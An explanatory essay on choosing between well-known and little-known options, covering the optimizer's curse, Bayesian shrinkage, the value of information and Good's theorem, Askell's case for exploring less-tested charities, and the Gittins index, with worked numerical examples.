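# Information value of unfamiliar options and optimism in the face of uncertainty

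## Choosing among options known unequally well

Optimism in the face of uncertainty is a principle for repeated decisions. It favors trying an option whose value is unclear, because the trial yields information that later decisions can use. Statisticians and computer scientists have studied the principle in medicine, online advertising and other settings where someone chooses repeatedly among the same few alternatives. Decision analysts, who advise on single large choices, give advice that seems to be the opposite. They often favor the better-known option, because an option that looks good on thin evidence probably looks good partly by luck. Both pieces of advice are sound, and which one applies depends mostly on whether the decision-maker will face later choices where the information is useful.

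In this example, option A has succeeded in 54 of 90 trials and option B in 7 of 10. The options could be two treatments or two suppliers, as long as each has a fixed success rate that the decision-maker doesn't know and has to estimate. The raw averages are 0.60 for A and 0.70 for B, so anyone who ranks by track record picks B. But the standard error, roughly the typical distance between an average and the true rate, is about 0.05 for A and 0.14 for B. B's lead of 0.10 is smaller than the standard error of B's average alone.

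### The optimizer's curse

In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler coined the term "optimizer's curse" for the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to be worth less than its estimate. Their simplest example, reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), has three options that are all worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates each one separately and picks the highest estimate. The estimates are unbiased, meaning their errors average zero, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Because the true values are all zero, the highest estimate is the largest of three random errors, which averages 0.85. The chosen option therefore falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average, even though each estimate is unbiased. The average shortfall is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with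 four and 1.54 with ten.

The errors need not be normally distributed. The proof in Ben-Haim's notes compares the chosen option with the truly best one. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high, or the analyst would not have chosen it, and its true value is at most as high. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's. The best option is the same whatever the estimates turn out to be, so its overestimate averages zero, and the chosen option's must average zero or more.

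The average disappointment depends on how close the options' true values are, and it is largest when they are equal. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with evenly spaced true values, but an error made their original disappointment figures too low, and they published a correction in 2007. With a gap of one standard deviation between neighbouring options, the corrected average disappointment is 0.54 (originally 0.22), even though the analyst picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. It falls to 0.07 only when the gap reaches three standard deviations.

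The curse is weaker when the estimates share errors. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the analyst will pick an overestimated option. If the errors always match, as they might when both estimates rest on the same guess about how much oil a field holds, that chance falls to 50 per cent, and the analyst no longer overestimates the chosen option on average.

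Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse lies in the inflated expectation, and that picking the highest estimate may still be a perfectly good decision. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, likewise separates estimating a winner's value from choosing well, and finds that the best correction depends on which of these the decision-maker is after. If options come from a common pool and the estimates are all equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, but the decision-maker should expect less of it than the estimate suggests. When some estimates are less reliable than others, the inflated expectation can lead to a wrong choice.

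### Why little-known options crowd the top

The standard error of an average over n trials is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single trial. *The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) is named after this formula because of the damage people have done in ignorance of it. Suppose A and B both had a true success rate of 0.60. Ten trials of B would still average 0.70 or better about 38 per cent of the time, while ninety trials of A would do so about 3 per cent of the time. Averages of 0.50 or worse would be about as common for each option. Little-known options therefore appear too often at both the top and the bottom of a ranking, and people who pick from the top don't see the ones at the bottom.

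Wainer's main example is the American enthusiasm for small schools. In the 1990s several large foundations began paying to split big schools into smaller ones, and supporters pointed out that small schools were over-represented among high performers. Wainer and Harris Zwerling checked the fifth-grade scores of 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. The smallest 3 per cent of schools made up six of the top 50, four times their share, but also nine of the bottom 50. Across all the schools, size had almost no relation to fifth-grade scores, though among eleventh-graders the larger schools did better. A small school has few pupils, so a handful of strong or weak children can move its average to the top or bottom of the rankings. Riggan, Manton and colleagues (1991) describe the same problem in environmental health. If authorities use local disease rates to decide where to clean up first, chance variation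 systematically leads them to the smallest populations.

A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay by the blogger lukeprog, illustrates how this affects a choice between a known option and several unknown ones. The commenter imagines ten boxes of gold coins with an estimate on each lid. The first lid reads 50 and has almost no error. Each of the other nine shows the true number plus the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. These nine boxes each held 45 coins, but when the commenter generated their estimates at random, five came out above 50, the highest at 60. A person who trusted the lids would have chosen the box marked 60 and received 45 coins instead of 50.

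### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's proposed remedy is to combine the estimate of an option's value with what one knew beforehand, rather than treat the estimate as the value itself. This prior knowledge is expressed as a prior, a probability distribution that describes how good options of this kind tend to be. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each possible success rate by the probability of the observed record at that rate, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one. The posterior mean is the option's expected value given the prior and the data.

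For counts of successes and failures, the prior can be a Beta(10,10) distribution, which is proportional to p⁹(1−p)⁹, where p is the success rate. It is centred on 0.5 and puts most options between 0.3 and 0.7. A's record of 54 successes and 36 failures contributes the factor p⁵⁴(1−p)³⁶. Multiplying the two gives p⁶³(1−p)⁴⁵, the shape of a Beta(64,46) distribution, which has a mean of 64/110. In effect, the prior adds ten imaginary successes and ten imaginary failures to each record.

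| Option | Record | Raw average | Weight on the raw average | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 of 90 | 0.600 | 90/110 = 0.82 | 64/110 = 0.582 |
| B | 7 of 10 | 0.700 | 10/30 = 0.33 | 17/30 = 0.567 |

The ranking reverses because each posterior mean is a weighted average of the option's own record and the typical rate of 0.5, and the weight on the record grows with the number of trials. This pull towards the typical value, which statisticians call shrinkage, lowers A's estimate by less than 0.02 and B's by more than 0.13.

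Ranking by posterior means also removes the curse. A posterior mean is right on average for a given set of data, and the choice of winner depends only on the data, so choosing the highest posterior mean introduces no new bias. An unbiased estimate, by contrast, is right on average for a given true value, but the decision-maker knows only the estimates.

All this holds only if the prior is a fair description of the options, and Ben-Haim asks where the distributions are supposed to come from. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, who work on online experiments at Meta, warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) that Bayesian estimates are arguably most sensitive to the prior when someone has selected the winners. They propose adjusting the shrinkage separately for each experiment, so that the estimates depend less on the prior.

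A and B illustrate that sensitivity. If the prior stays centred at 0.5 but counts for 10 imaginary trials instead of 20, B again has the higher estimate, 0.60 to 0.59. (The order flips at about 13 trials.) B also leads if the prior still counts for 20 trials but assumes that the typical option succeeds more than about 53 per cent of the time. The reversal therefore depends on an assumption about what options like A and B are usually like, which the two records alone can't establish. With results from several dozen comparable options, one could estimate the prior from the data, in what statisticians call a hierarchical model. Without them, the prior is a judgment, and a reasonable person could hold one that favours B.

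### The case for the familiar option

Familiarity preference means choosing the better-known of two options that look about equally good. Shrinkage gives a reason for this preference other than timidity or habit. If B had succeeded in 6 of its 10 trials, its raw average would have matched A's at 0.60, but with the Beta(10,10) prior its posterior mean would have been 0.533, below A's 0.582. With the actual records, A, the familiar option, has the higher posterior mean even though its raw average is 0.10 lower. The argument compares only expected success rates, so even a decision-maker who is indifferent to uncertainty should accept it. It also applies when both estimates are honest, as long as they differ in precision.

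However, shrinkage helps the familiar option only when the options look better than typical, because it pulls estimates towards the typical value from both sides. Records of 36 in 90 and 4 in 10 both average 0.40, which is below the typical value, and their posterior means are 0.418 and 0.467, so the little-known option is the better bet. People mostly choose among options that look good, so the argument often favours the familiar one, but it doesn't justify always preferring the option one knows best.

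The advantage can also be slight. A leads B by about 0.015, and their posterior distributions overlap so much that a normal approximation still gives B a roughly 44 per cent chance of having the higher true rate.

### When the choice repeats

The standard model of repeated choice is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. In each round the decision-maker picks one of several options with unknown payoff distributions and sees only that option's outcome. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives the example of a doctor, who learns how a patient responds to the treatment given but never how the same patient would have responded to another. The horizon is the number of choices still to be made.

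*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012), a survey of the field, describes the difficulty as a balance between exploitation, which is staying with the option that has given the best rewards so far, and exploration, which is trying other options to learn whether they might give better rewards later. Methods differ in how they mix the two. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule picks the option with the highest value still compatible with the data, while the lower confidence bound (LCB) rule, which suits final choices, picks the option whose lowest compatible value is highest.

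Researchers usually judge a method by its regret, the payoff lost compared with always choosing the option that is in fact best. If the best option has an average payoff of μ* and the option chosen in round t has an average payoff of μₜ, then over T rounds

Regret = T·μ* − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_T).

If B's true success rate were 0.65 and A's were 0.60, a hundred choices of A would have a regret of 5 successes. Analysts use regret to compare methods, but the decision-maker cannot calculate it while choosing, because it depends on the true rates, which the decision-maker doesn't know.

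The strongest objection to familiarity preference is that the case for it treats the choice as the last one. A posterior mean measures only the reward expected from the current choice. If more choices follow, trying B yields a reward and also helps show whether to choose B later, while one more trial of A, after ninety, teaches almost nothing. Never trying B again can forfeit a lot of reward. Foster and Rakhlin give an example in which one option always yields 1/2 and another yields 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0. A decision-maker tries each once and from then on picks whichever has the higher average. With probability 1/4, the second option yields 0 on its single trial. Its average then stays at 0 because the decision-maker never tries it again, and the expected loss is 1/4 in every later round compared with choosing the second option.

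## What can be learned from an unfamiliar option, and what that is worth

The value of information is how much better later choices can be expected to turn out because of what someone learns from an action or observation. It depends on which choices are still to come. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) uses the example of a walk to the shops. Checking the forecast is useful because it may change whether the walker takes an umbrella. A walker who would take one regardless gains nothing practical by checking.

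Suppose a familiar option has a known 0.6 chance of success. An unfamiliar option has an unknown chance of success, and the decision-maker considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, so its expected chance is 0.5. This flat prior is a Beta(1,1) distribution, which is equivalent to one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. A decision-maker who will choose only once should take the familiar option.

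Suppose a neighbour has just tried the unfamiliar option and offers to say how it went. A success, which has probability 1/2, would raise the estimate to 2/3, and the decision-maker would switch. A failure would lower it to 1/3, and the decision-maker would stay with the familiar option. With the neighbour's report, the expected chance of success is ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.600 = 0.633, so the report is worth 0.033 of a success.

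### Good's theorem

The report could not have had a negative value, because free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who maximises it. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) goes through the proof, which rests on a single inequality.

Suppose an observation has n possible results. For each act a and result k, let f(a,k) be the probability of the result multiplied by the expected utility of the act given that result. Adding these up over all the results gives the act's expected utility before the observation. Someone who chooses without looking therefore expects

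max over a of [f(a,1) + f(a,2) + … + f(a,n)].

Someone who looks first can pick a different act for each result, and expects

[max over a of f(a,1)] + [max over a of f(a,2)] + … + [max over a of f(a,n)].

Let a* be the best act for someone who doesn't look. Each bracket in the sum for looking first is at least f(a*,k), because the person can still choose a* whatever the result. The sum of the brackets is therefore at least f(a*,1) + … + f(a*,n), which is what the person expects without looking.

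A person who sees the result can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. In the neighbour example, the familiar option contributes 0.300 under each result, while the unfamiliar one contributes 0.333 under a success and 0.167 under a failure. Choosing the same option under both results gives at most 0.600, while choosing the better option under each result gives 0.633.

Information is worth something only if it could change a later choice, because the two expectations are equal exactly when a single act is best whatever the result. If the familiar option succeeded 70 per cent of the time, the neighbour's report would be worthless for one choice, since even a success would raise the estimate for the unfamiliar option only to 0.667, which is still below 0.7. With reports from two neighbours, both would be successes with probability 1/3, and the estimate would then be 0.75,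 so the expected gain would be 1/3 × 0.05, or about 0.017. A trial too small to change the choice by itself can therefore still be worth running as part of a larger one.

Good was responding to an old puzzle, which Torsell traces to John Maynard Keynes, among others. Keynes asked in 1921 whether, of two equal probabilities, we ought to prefer the one that rests on more knowledge, and he found the question "highly perplexing". Frank Ramsey sketched a version of Good's theorem in the 1920s without publishing it, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931. Keynes's question is close to the one about familiarity preference, but the theorem gives a reason to gather more evidence before acting, not a reason to prefer the option that already has the most evidence behind it.

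In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms sets out the proof's assumptions. One is that observing something doesn't change it. This fails in an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but uses it up by lighting it to check that it is dry. The proof also assumes that the decision-maker expects to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best option. Someone who expects to misread the result, or to act against it, may do better not to look.

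The theorem also depends on the choice of decision theory. Skyrms shows that it fails under Richard Jeffrey's theory, which values an act partly for what it indicates about the world, including things the act doesn't affect. His example is a variant of Newcomb's problem. A chooser can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that covers $1,000. The opaque box covers $1,000,000 only if an experimenter predicted that the chooser would take it alone. The experimenter now offers a free look under the opaque box. A follower of Jeffrey's theory will presumably refuse, because after looking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and taking both is a sign that the million isn't there.

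Choices between treatments or suppliers seldom have this structure, but they often involve uncertain evidence. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the theorem to that case. The theorem can fail for people with ambiguity aversion, who prefer known probabilities to unknown ones. For everyone else, the main practical limit is that the information must be free.

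### When the trial uses up a round

If no neighbour has tried the unfamiliar option, the decision-maker has to try it and give up the familiar option for one round, which loses 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 of a success on average. The table compares trying the unfamiliar option first, and choosing optimally from then on, with taking the familiar option every time. The last column is the value of the information from the first trial.

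| Rounds | Unfamiliar option first | Familiar option throughout | Gain in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 1.133 | 1.200 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 1.783 | 1.800 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 2.433 | 2.400 | 0.133 |

With only one round, the trial loses 0.1 because there is no later choice for it to improve. With two rounds, the trial yields 0.5 and the second round yields 0.633, as it did with the neighbour's report.

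With three rounds, if the first trial fails, the decision-maker returns to the familiar option for the remaining two rounds, which yields 1.2. If it succeeds, it is best to try the unfamiliar option again, with an expected payoff of 0.667. A second success, which has probability 2/3, raises the estimate to 0.75, while a failure lowers it to 0.5 and the decision-maker returns to the familiar option. The two rounds after a first success are therefore worth 0.667 + ⅔ × 0.75 + ⅓ × 0.6 = 1.367. The total for all three rounds is 0.5 + ½ × 1.367 + ½ × 1.2 = 1.783.

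The fourth round makes the trial worthwhile. After a first failure, the three remaining rounds go to the familiar option and yield 1.8. After a first success, a second trial yields 0.667 on average. If it succeeds, the last two rounds are worth 0.75 + ¾ × 0.8 + ¼ × 0.6 = 1.5, and if it fails they are worth 1.2. The three rounds after a first success are therefore worth 0.667 + ⅔ × 1.5 + ⅓ × 1.2 = 2.067. The total is 0.5 + ½ × 2.067 + ½ × 1.8 = 2.433, compared with 2.4 from four familiar rounds.

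The advantage of 0.033 is an average over two equally likely cases. If the first trial succeeds, the decision-maker can expect 3.067 successes instead of 2.4. If it fails, the expected number is only 1.8, and the trial looks like a mistake afterwards.

Over very many rounds, the loss per round from testing the unfamiliar option becomes negligible, and the decision-maker averages nearly the better of the two rates. With probability 0.6 the unfamiliar option is worse, and the decision-maker gets the familiar option's rate of 0.6. With probability 0.4 it is better, and its rate then averages 0.8. The long-run average is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68 a round. This is more than the 0.6 from always choosing the familiar option, so it can be right to start with the unfamiliar option even when it is probably worse and has a lower average rate.

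This result depends on how uncertain the decision-maker is. If the unfamiliar option had the Beta(10,10) prior from the earlier example, its mean would still be 0.5, but with much less spread. Four successes in a row would raise the estimate only to 14/24, or 0.583. That is still below 0.6, so nothing the decision-maker could see in four rounds would justify having tried the option.

### Askell's argument for the less-tested option

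In *The Moral Value of Information*, a talk for effective altruists, the philosopher Amanda Askell (2017) applies this kind of reasoning to charity. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with the money and time they give, and many of them prefer interventions with strong evidence behind them. Askell argues that when two interventions have the same expected value, effective altruists should usually prefer the one with less evidence.

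She argues against the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose blog post *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) criticizes donors who multiply a string of rough guesses and give wherever the product is highest. Such a donor would let a child drown rather than ruin a $1,000 suit, on a wild guess that giving the $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. GiveWell generally prefers a donation with strong evidence that it does a lot of good to one with weak evidence that it does far more.

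The formal part of GiveWell's case is shrinkage. GiveWell illustrates it by comparing a new restaurant with 3 reviews averaging 5 stars to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. A beer-rating site that GiveWell cites adds ten imaginary reviews to each beer at the site's average score of 3.66. Under that rule, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

Askell's argument starts where that adjustment ends. It has four steps.

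1. Two options have equal expected "concrete" value, her term for everything except what they teach, but one has much less evidence behind it.
2. Beliefs that rest on less evidence are less resilient, meaning that new evidence is likely to move them further.
3. The further a result may move a belief, the more useful it is for later choices.
4. An option's full value includes the value of this information, so the less-tested option is the better choice.

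Askell explains resilience with two coins. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias should give heads a probability of 0.5, and so should someone who has flipped a coin a million times and seen heads about half the time. After five heads in a row, the probability of heads rises to 6/7, or 0.857, for the untested coin if the prior is flat, but only to about 0.5000025 for the tested coin. In the questions after the talk, she added that resilience concerns how one expects a belief to move, as when a trial will shift a probability from 0.5 to either 0.7 or 0.2. Reporting only the 0.5 omits this expected movement.

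Her main illustration is a drug trial. Doctors can't tell two diseases apart. Drug A adds 10 years of life for patients with one of them and nothing for patients with the other, and drug B does the reverse, so each adds 5 years on average. Both are thoroughly tested, but drug C is new. It works equally well against both diseases and adds either 2 years or 10, with even odds, for an average of 6. Each treatment costs $100, and a $5,000 trial would show whether drug C adds 2 years or 10.

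Without the trial, doctors would prescribe C and expect 6 years per patient. With it, they would keep prescribing C if it turned out to add 10 years, and return to A or B if it added only 2. Patients would then gain ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5 years on average, which is 1.5 more than without the trial. Askell puts the break-even point at 2,000 patients, but her own figures give 200, which strengthens her case for the trial. The $5,000 spent on the trial would have paid for 50 treatments at 6 years each, or 300 years in total, and a gain of 1.5 years per patient makes up that loss after 200 patients. For example, a $25,000 budget buys either 250 treatments at 6 years each, or the trial and 200 treatments at 7.5 years each, and both come to 1,500 years.

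Information can also be worth its cost within a single case, where the later choice it informs is which drug to give the same patient. If a $60 test could tell the two diseases apart, a doctor could spend $160 on the test and the right drug and gain 10 years. That is 0.0625 years per dollar, slightly better than the 0.06 from prescribing C without the test.

Askell (2019) defends the same conclusion in a book chapter, *Evidence neutrality and the moral value of information*. According to Greaves and Pummer (2019), who edited the volume, *Effective altruism*, she argues by analogy with the bandit problem and attributes the common preference for well-tested options to ambiguity aversion.

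Askell and GiveWell disagree less than it may seem. Askell's estimate for drug C already includes a sceptical prior, which brings the large benefit seen in one early trial down to about six years. GiveWell's restaurants, at 3.97 and 4.70, aren't equal in expected value, so her argument doesn't apply to them as it stands. The remaining dispute is whether thin evidence should count against an option again after shrinkage has already lowered its estimate, and Good's theorem gives no reason why it should.

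GiveWell also objects that ranking options by estimated value gives no reason to pay for sceptical inquiry into the leading one. The objection is fair against someone who treats the estimate as the true value and so thinks there is nothing to find out. But someone who keeps track of how wrong the estimate could be will often find a trial worth running, as the doctors do with drug C.

### How far the argument reaches

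Estimates that look equal are rarely equal after they are shrunk toward a prior. Askell concedes in her chapter that a sceptic may need substantial positive evidence before an intervention looks much better than doing nothing. GiveWell's post gives a formula for extreme cases, with value scaled so that typical actions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an action's claimed value is X, with a standard error that is also X, the adjusted estimate is X/(X² + 1), so a claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1. In a later post, GiveWell defends requiring a minimum level of cost-effectiveness and, beyond that, considering how robust the evidence is.

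A trial can still be worthwhile when the estimates are unequal, because shrinkage lowers the estimate without resolving the uncertainty about the action's value. In GiveWell's formula, the action with a claimed value of 10 still has a standard deviation of 0.995 after the adjustment, so the decision-maker knows hardly more about it than about an action nobody has studied.

In the drug example, let q be the probability that drug C adds 10 years. If q is below 0.375, C's expected benefit is less than the 5 years from A, so doctors would prescribe A by default. The trial then gives up 50 treatments at 5 years each, or 250 years, and with probability q it leads to a gain of 5 years for each later patient. It breaks even after 50/q later patients.

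| Probability that C adds 10 years | Expected years from C | Patients needed to repay the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 200 |
| 0.375 | 5.0 | 133 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 2.1 | 5,000 |

The trial becomes worthwhile soonest when C and A look equally good, as Askell's argument assumes. It can still be worthwhile when C looks much worse, if there are enough patients. Askell made a similar point in a podcast interview, *Amanda Askell on tackling the ethics of infinity* (Wiblin and Harris 2018). A good deal of trial evidence supports insecticide-treated bed nets, while a more experimental malaria programme might do almost nothing or might be excellent. She said the experimental programme can deserve the money even if its expected effect is lower, because donors will learn from the result whether to fund it again.

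Low resilience does not always make information valuable, because a belief can change a lot without changing any choice. In Askell's example, a probability of 0.5 will move to either 0.7 or 0.2. The chances of these results must be 0.6 and 0.4, since the average has to stay at 0.5. If the alternative is known to succeed half the time, the information is worth 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for each later choice, because there is a 0.6 chance of finding an option that is better by 0.2. If the alternative succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the information is worth nothing, because the alternative is better whatever the result.

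An unreliable trial can also be worthless. Suppose the trial of drug C, again with even odds, gives the right verdict only 60 per cent of the time. After an unfavourable verdict, C would still add an expected 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 years, which is more than A's 5, so doctors would prescribe C whatever the verdict. At 80 per cent reliability, an unfavourable verdict would make them switch, but the gain would be only 0.7 years per patient, and the trial would need about 430 patients to break even. Wiblin objected in the interview that the argument works only if someone gets a good measurement of the impact. Some effects, such as those on the distant future, may be as unclear after the work as before, and Askell agreed that gathering information doesn't solve that problem.

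The same limits apply to the two options introduced at the start, A with 90 trials and B with 10, whose estimates after shrinkage were 0.582 and 0.567. One more success would raise B's estimate only to 0.581, still below A's, so a single trial of B couldn't change the next choice. A would have to fail three times in a row for its estimate to fall below B's. Learning B's exact success rate, however, would be worth about 0.028 successes per later choice, by a normal approximation, compared with about 0.012 for learning A's. Askell is right that there is more to learn from the less familiar option, but learning it may take many trials.

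Information about an option is valuable only if someone can use it. Askell's conditions for exploring are that the option is highly uncertain, resolving the uncertainty would bring large benefits, and finding out would take few resources and do little harm through delay. She thinks effective altruists often meet these conditions, since their movement may last for generations and its members can reuse what is learned.

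A single clinic may not meet them. Suppose a clinic treats 40 patients a year for the two diseases, gives up 300 years of patients' lives to run the trial of drug C, and keeps the result to itself. It needs five years to make up the loss. If a better drug replaces all three after two years, the clinic will have gained only 80 × 1.5 = 120 years of life. If it shares the result with nine clinics of the same size and they all act on it, the ten clinics together make up the loss in six months, though most of the benefit goes to the other clinics' patients. A clinic that counts only its own patients would therefore turn down a trial that is well worth running for patients as a whole.

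## The Gittins index: an exact price for an uncertain option

In the four-round example, the unfamiliar option was worth trying when the familiar one succeeded 60 per cent of the time, but it would not have been if the familiar one had succeeded more than about 61.6 per cent of the time. This break-even rate measures the value of the unfamiliar option, including what the decision-maker can learn from it. The Gittins index is the same kind of measure for choices with no fixed end. It is the payoff of a fully known option that would make the decision-maker indifferent between that option and the uncertain one.

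The statisticians Gittins and Jones presented the index at a conference in Budapest in 1972. Under certain conditions, the best policy for a bandit problem is to choose the option with the highest index in every round. Few people had expected such a simple answer. In *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, Weber retells a story in which a well-known researcher asked another what he would say if told that the bandit problem had been solved. The other replied that it was not the kind of problem anyone could solve. The problem had been difficult because every option's value seemed to depend on all the others. An option's index depends only on that option, so a decision-maker with fifty options can calculate each index separately and then compare them.

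### Two definitions

The index weighs later rounds against the current one, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t rounds from now counts for γᵗ of its face value. One can also read γ as the chance that there will be another round after this one. The average number of rounds is then 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

Suppose the only alternative to the uncertain option is a known option that pays λ every round. Someone who switches to the known option will never switch back, because it teaches nothing and the uncertain option's record doesn't change in the meantime. The only decision is therefore when to stop trying the uncertain option. Let τ be the round in which the decision-maker stops, under some rule that uses only the results seen so far. Trying the option until τ is better than taking λ during those rounds if the expected discounted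 reward up to τ exceeds λ times the expected discounted number of rounds. The highest λ that any stopping rule can match is

G = max over τ of E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1)·r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)],

where rₜ is the reward in round t and the decision-maker makes at least one trial. This ratio of discounted reward to discounted time is the second definition of the index, and it gives the same number as the first.

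For an untried option with a flat prior and γ = 0.9, trying it exactly five times gives a ratio of 0.5, as does any other fixed number of trials, because every trial has an expected reward of 0.5. Continuing until the first failure yields an average of 1.73 discounted successes in 2.56 discounted rounds, a ratio of 0.677. The best rule allows some failures after a good run and gives 0.703, which is the index. The index is higher than the mean because the decision-maker can stay longer when the results are good and leave early when they are bad.

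### Calculating the index

Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, sets out a method and supplies software for it, in response to a common belief that the index is too hard to compute. For an option that either succeeds or fails, let s and f be the numbers of successes and failures, including the imaginary ones in the prior. Let V(s,f) be the expected gain from having the uncertain option available, compared with taking λ in every round. The chance of success on the next trial is m = s/(s+f), and

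V(s,f) = max{0, m − λ + γ[m·V(s+1,f) + (1−m)·V(s,f+1)]}.

The zero is the value of switching to the known option at once. The other expression is the gain or loss from one more trial plus the discounted value of the position it leads to. Edwards assumes that learning ends after some large number of trials and works backwards from there to the present. λ is below the index if V is positive at the starting record, and at or above it if V is zero. Repeatedly halving the range of possible values soon gives a close estimate of the index.

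For an impatient decision-maker with γ = 0.5 and a flat prior, the index is about 0.559. One trial of the uncertain option yields 0.5 on average, which is 0.059 less than a known option that yields 0.559. If the trial fails, the decision-maker switches to the known option. If it succeeds, the right to continue is worth 0.236. A success has probability 0.5 and its benefits start one round later, so this right contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.236 = 0.059, which exactly offsets the trial's average loss.

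Edwards calculated indices for 5,151 different records, to within 0.0001, in just over four minutes on one computer. Working out the best policy for all the options together takes far longer. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) gives formulas for the number of calculations each method needs. For three treatments, looking 100 rounds ahead, the joint method needs about 1.1 billion calculations and the index method needs 4,851. The number for the index method stays the same however many treatments there are.

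### The learning component

The index is the expected immediate reward, which here is the posterior mean, plus an exploration bonus. Gittins and Wang (1992), in *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices*, call this bonus the learning component. They prove that when two options have the same mean, the more uncertain one has the larger learning component, for both success-or-failure and normally distributed outcomes.

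The table uses published index values from Weber and from Villar and colleagues. Every row has a posterior mean of 0.5 under a flat prior, so the options differ only in how much evidence there is about them.

| Record | Index at γ = 0.9 | Learning component | Index at γ = 0.99 | Learning component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untried | 0.703 | 0.203 | 0.870 | 0.370 |
| 1 success, 1 failure | 0.635 | 0.135 | 0.784 | 0.284 |
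| 3 successes, 3 failures | 0.581 | 0.081 | 0.695 | 0.195 |
| 5 successes, 5 failures | 0.558 | 0.058 | 0.650 | 0.150 |

At γ = 0.99, someone should try the untried option even if the alternative is known to succeed 86 per cent of the time. The untried option has only an even chance of success, but a flat prior gives it a 14 per cent chance of being better than the alternative, and the decision-maker can expect a hundred rounds. With only two rounds expected, at γ = 0.5, the learning component falls to 0.059, and it is zero for someone who cares only about the current round.

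The learning component also shrinks as data accumulate, and at γ = 0.9 it shrinks faster than the uncertainty. Between the first row and the last, the posterior standard deviation falls by about half, from 0.29 to 0.14, while the learning component falls by more than two thirds. More data leave less to discover, and each further trial can change the estimate less. Edwards notes that for an option with a long record, the posterior mean approximates the index well.

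An option can therefore rank first even if its mean is lower. In an example from Weber, one drug has succeeded once and failed twice, and another has succeeded 5 times and failed 6 times. Their posterior means under a flat prior are 0.400 and 0.462. (Weber's slides give slightly higher means because they add the prior twice.) At γ = 0.9 the first drug has a slightly higher index (0.5163 against 0.5156), so the next patient should get it.

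The preference for the less familiar option can be much stronger when later rounds carry more weight. At γ = 0.99, an option that has failed its only trial has an index of 0.7005, compared with 0.695 for an option with three successes and three failures. At γ = 0.9, the same two options rank in the opposite order, with indices of 0.500 and 0.581.

The same happens with options A and B from the start, where shrinkage put A narrowly ahead. A normal approximation gives indices of about 0.61 for A and 0.64 for B at γ = 0.99, so a patient decision-maker should choose B. At γ = 0.9 both are about 0.59, too close to separate by this method. The index adds the learning component to the shrunken estimate, so it still corrects for B's lucky-looking record.

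### Why the highest index is the best choice

An index calculated for each option on its own is enough to choose optimally between them. Weber (1992) proves this in *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits*, using an argument about a gambler and hardly any algebra.

Suppose a casino charges a gambler for each play of an option, and the gambler keeps the rewards and may stop at any time. The fair charge is the highest charge per play at which the gambler would still be willing to start. The best stopping rule just breaks even at that charge, so the fair charge equals the index.

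If the results are poor, the option's index drops below the charge and the gambler would rather leave. The casino then lowers the charge to the current index, which makes it just worthwhile to continue. If the results are good, the casino leaves the charge unchanged. Weber calls this charge the prevailing charge. It equals the lowest index the option has had so far, so it never rises.

Now let the gambler move freely among several options, each with its own prevailing charge. The proof has three steps.

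1. No policy makes a profit on average. The casino sets each option's charge so that the gambler can at best break even on that option, and moving between options creates no new opportunities. Under any policy, then, the expected discounted rewards are at most equal to the expected discounted charges.
2. The gambler pays the largest discounted total by always playing the option with the highest prevailing charge. In Weber's example, the charges for one option would run 10, 10, 9, 5, 5, 3 and those for another 20, 15, 7, 4, 2, 2. Taking the highest available charge each time gives 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2. Because each sequence only falls, this puts all the charges in descending order, and the largest ones come when discounting has reduced them least.
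3. A gambler who always plays the option with the highest index breaks even exactly. The way to lose money is to leave an option while its index is above its prevailing charge, in the middle of a good run that the gambler has already paid for. Someone who follows the highest index stays until the run ends.

The highest-index policy therefore earns as much as it pays, and no other policy pays more. Since every other policy earns at most what it pays, none can earn more than the highest-index policy.

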